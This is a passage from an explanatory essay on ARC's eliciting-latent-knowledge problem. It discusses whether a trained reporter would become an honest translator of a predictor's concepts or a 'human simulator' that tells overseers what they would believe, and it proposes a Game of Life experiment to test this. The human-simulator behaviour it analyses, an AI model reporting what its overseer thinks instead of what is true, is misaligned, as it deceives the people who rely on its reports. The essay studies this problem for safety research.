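The absence of labels is attractive to ARC because an overseer's mistaken verdicts can't influence a dictionary built without them. However, all the models in the main experiments had learned from human text. One would also need a second space that contains human concepts. The obvious candidate is a language model, but it represents what people believe as well as what is true. In most scenes "there is a diamond" and "people think there is a diamond" are both true or both false, so a method that matches overall shapes might confuse the two without losing much accuracy.

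### What convergence would mean for a reporter

Strong convergence would weaken the argument from the Game of Life. The direct translator becomes larger than the human simulator only if the dictionary keeps growing. If a capable predictor's concepts resembled ours, the dictionary might stay as short as a linear map. Grandmasters have learned chess concepts from AlphaZero, which suggests that humans can understand at least some of a superhuman model's concepts.

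The agreement that researchers have measured is too coarse for the vault case, though, where the owner only cares whether the object on the pedestal is the real diamond. Almost any model would represent a diamond and a good fake as close neighbours, so two models could agree perfectly on neighbours even if only one of them recorded which object was on the pedestal.

Models can also resemble each other without resembling people. The pictures, captions and texts in these studies all came from people, who chose what to photograph and write about. A predictor trained on data from a building's sensors might not reflect those choices. Even if models converged fully, the overseer would still have to pick the direction for truth, since models could just as well converge on a representation of what people believe.

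### A deliberate mismatch

No published experiment appears to have deliberately built a mismatch in concepts, trained a reporter across it, and then checked which of ARC's two reporters emerged. The Game of Life would be a practical setting for such an experiment, with smaller blocks than in ARC's version.

A network would receive the cells at the start and predict the count in each block. A simple program with access only to the counts and a list of named objects would serve as the overseer. Experimenters would train the reporter on the program's verdicts in scenes where those verdicts are right, then test it on scenes where unrelated cells look like a moving D, or where a real D crosses unnoticed because other changes cancel it out. They can score every answer because they can see the cells.

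They could then repeat the experiment with objects made of more and more cells. If ARC's argument is right, a preference for small reporters should at some point stop producing the translator and start producing the simulator. If the reporter stayed honest as the objects grew, that would be the first experimental evidence against the argument. People understand cells, so the concepts would be foreign only to the simulated overseer, but ARC's example has the same limitation.

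### How the experiments compare with the four conditions

Othello-GPT meets the use condition, since edits to its internal representation of the board changed the moves it predicted. The evidence for the helix is also good, because the researchers traced how the model's layers build and use it. The orbit studies show that a concept can be read or learned, but not that the model relies on it.

The probes for boards and forces were trained on correct labels of the same kind as those in their tests, so they don't meet the clean labels condition. Jha and colleagues used no labels, but their translator doesn't answer questions about the world. None of these experiments meets the tie condition, because none had an overseer whose beliefs could differ from the truth. They also don't meet the novelty condition, which ontology mismatch requires, because "mine and yours", ellipses and angles on a dial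 are all human concepts, even if they weren't the ones people tried first.

Othello-GPT and the orbit models are therefore distant, partial counterparts of ontology mismatch. They involve two sets of concepts that differ, but no reporter that could have mistranslated between them. The convergence studies are not counterparts, because they measure how much such sets of concepts might differ and don't ask a model any questions.
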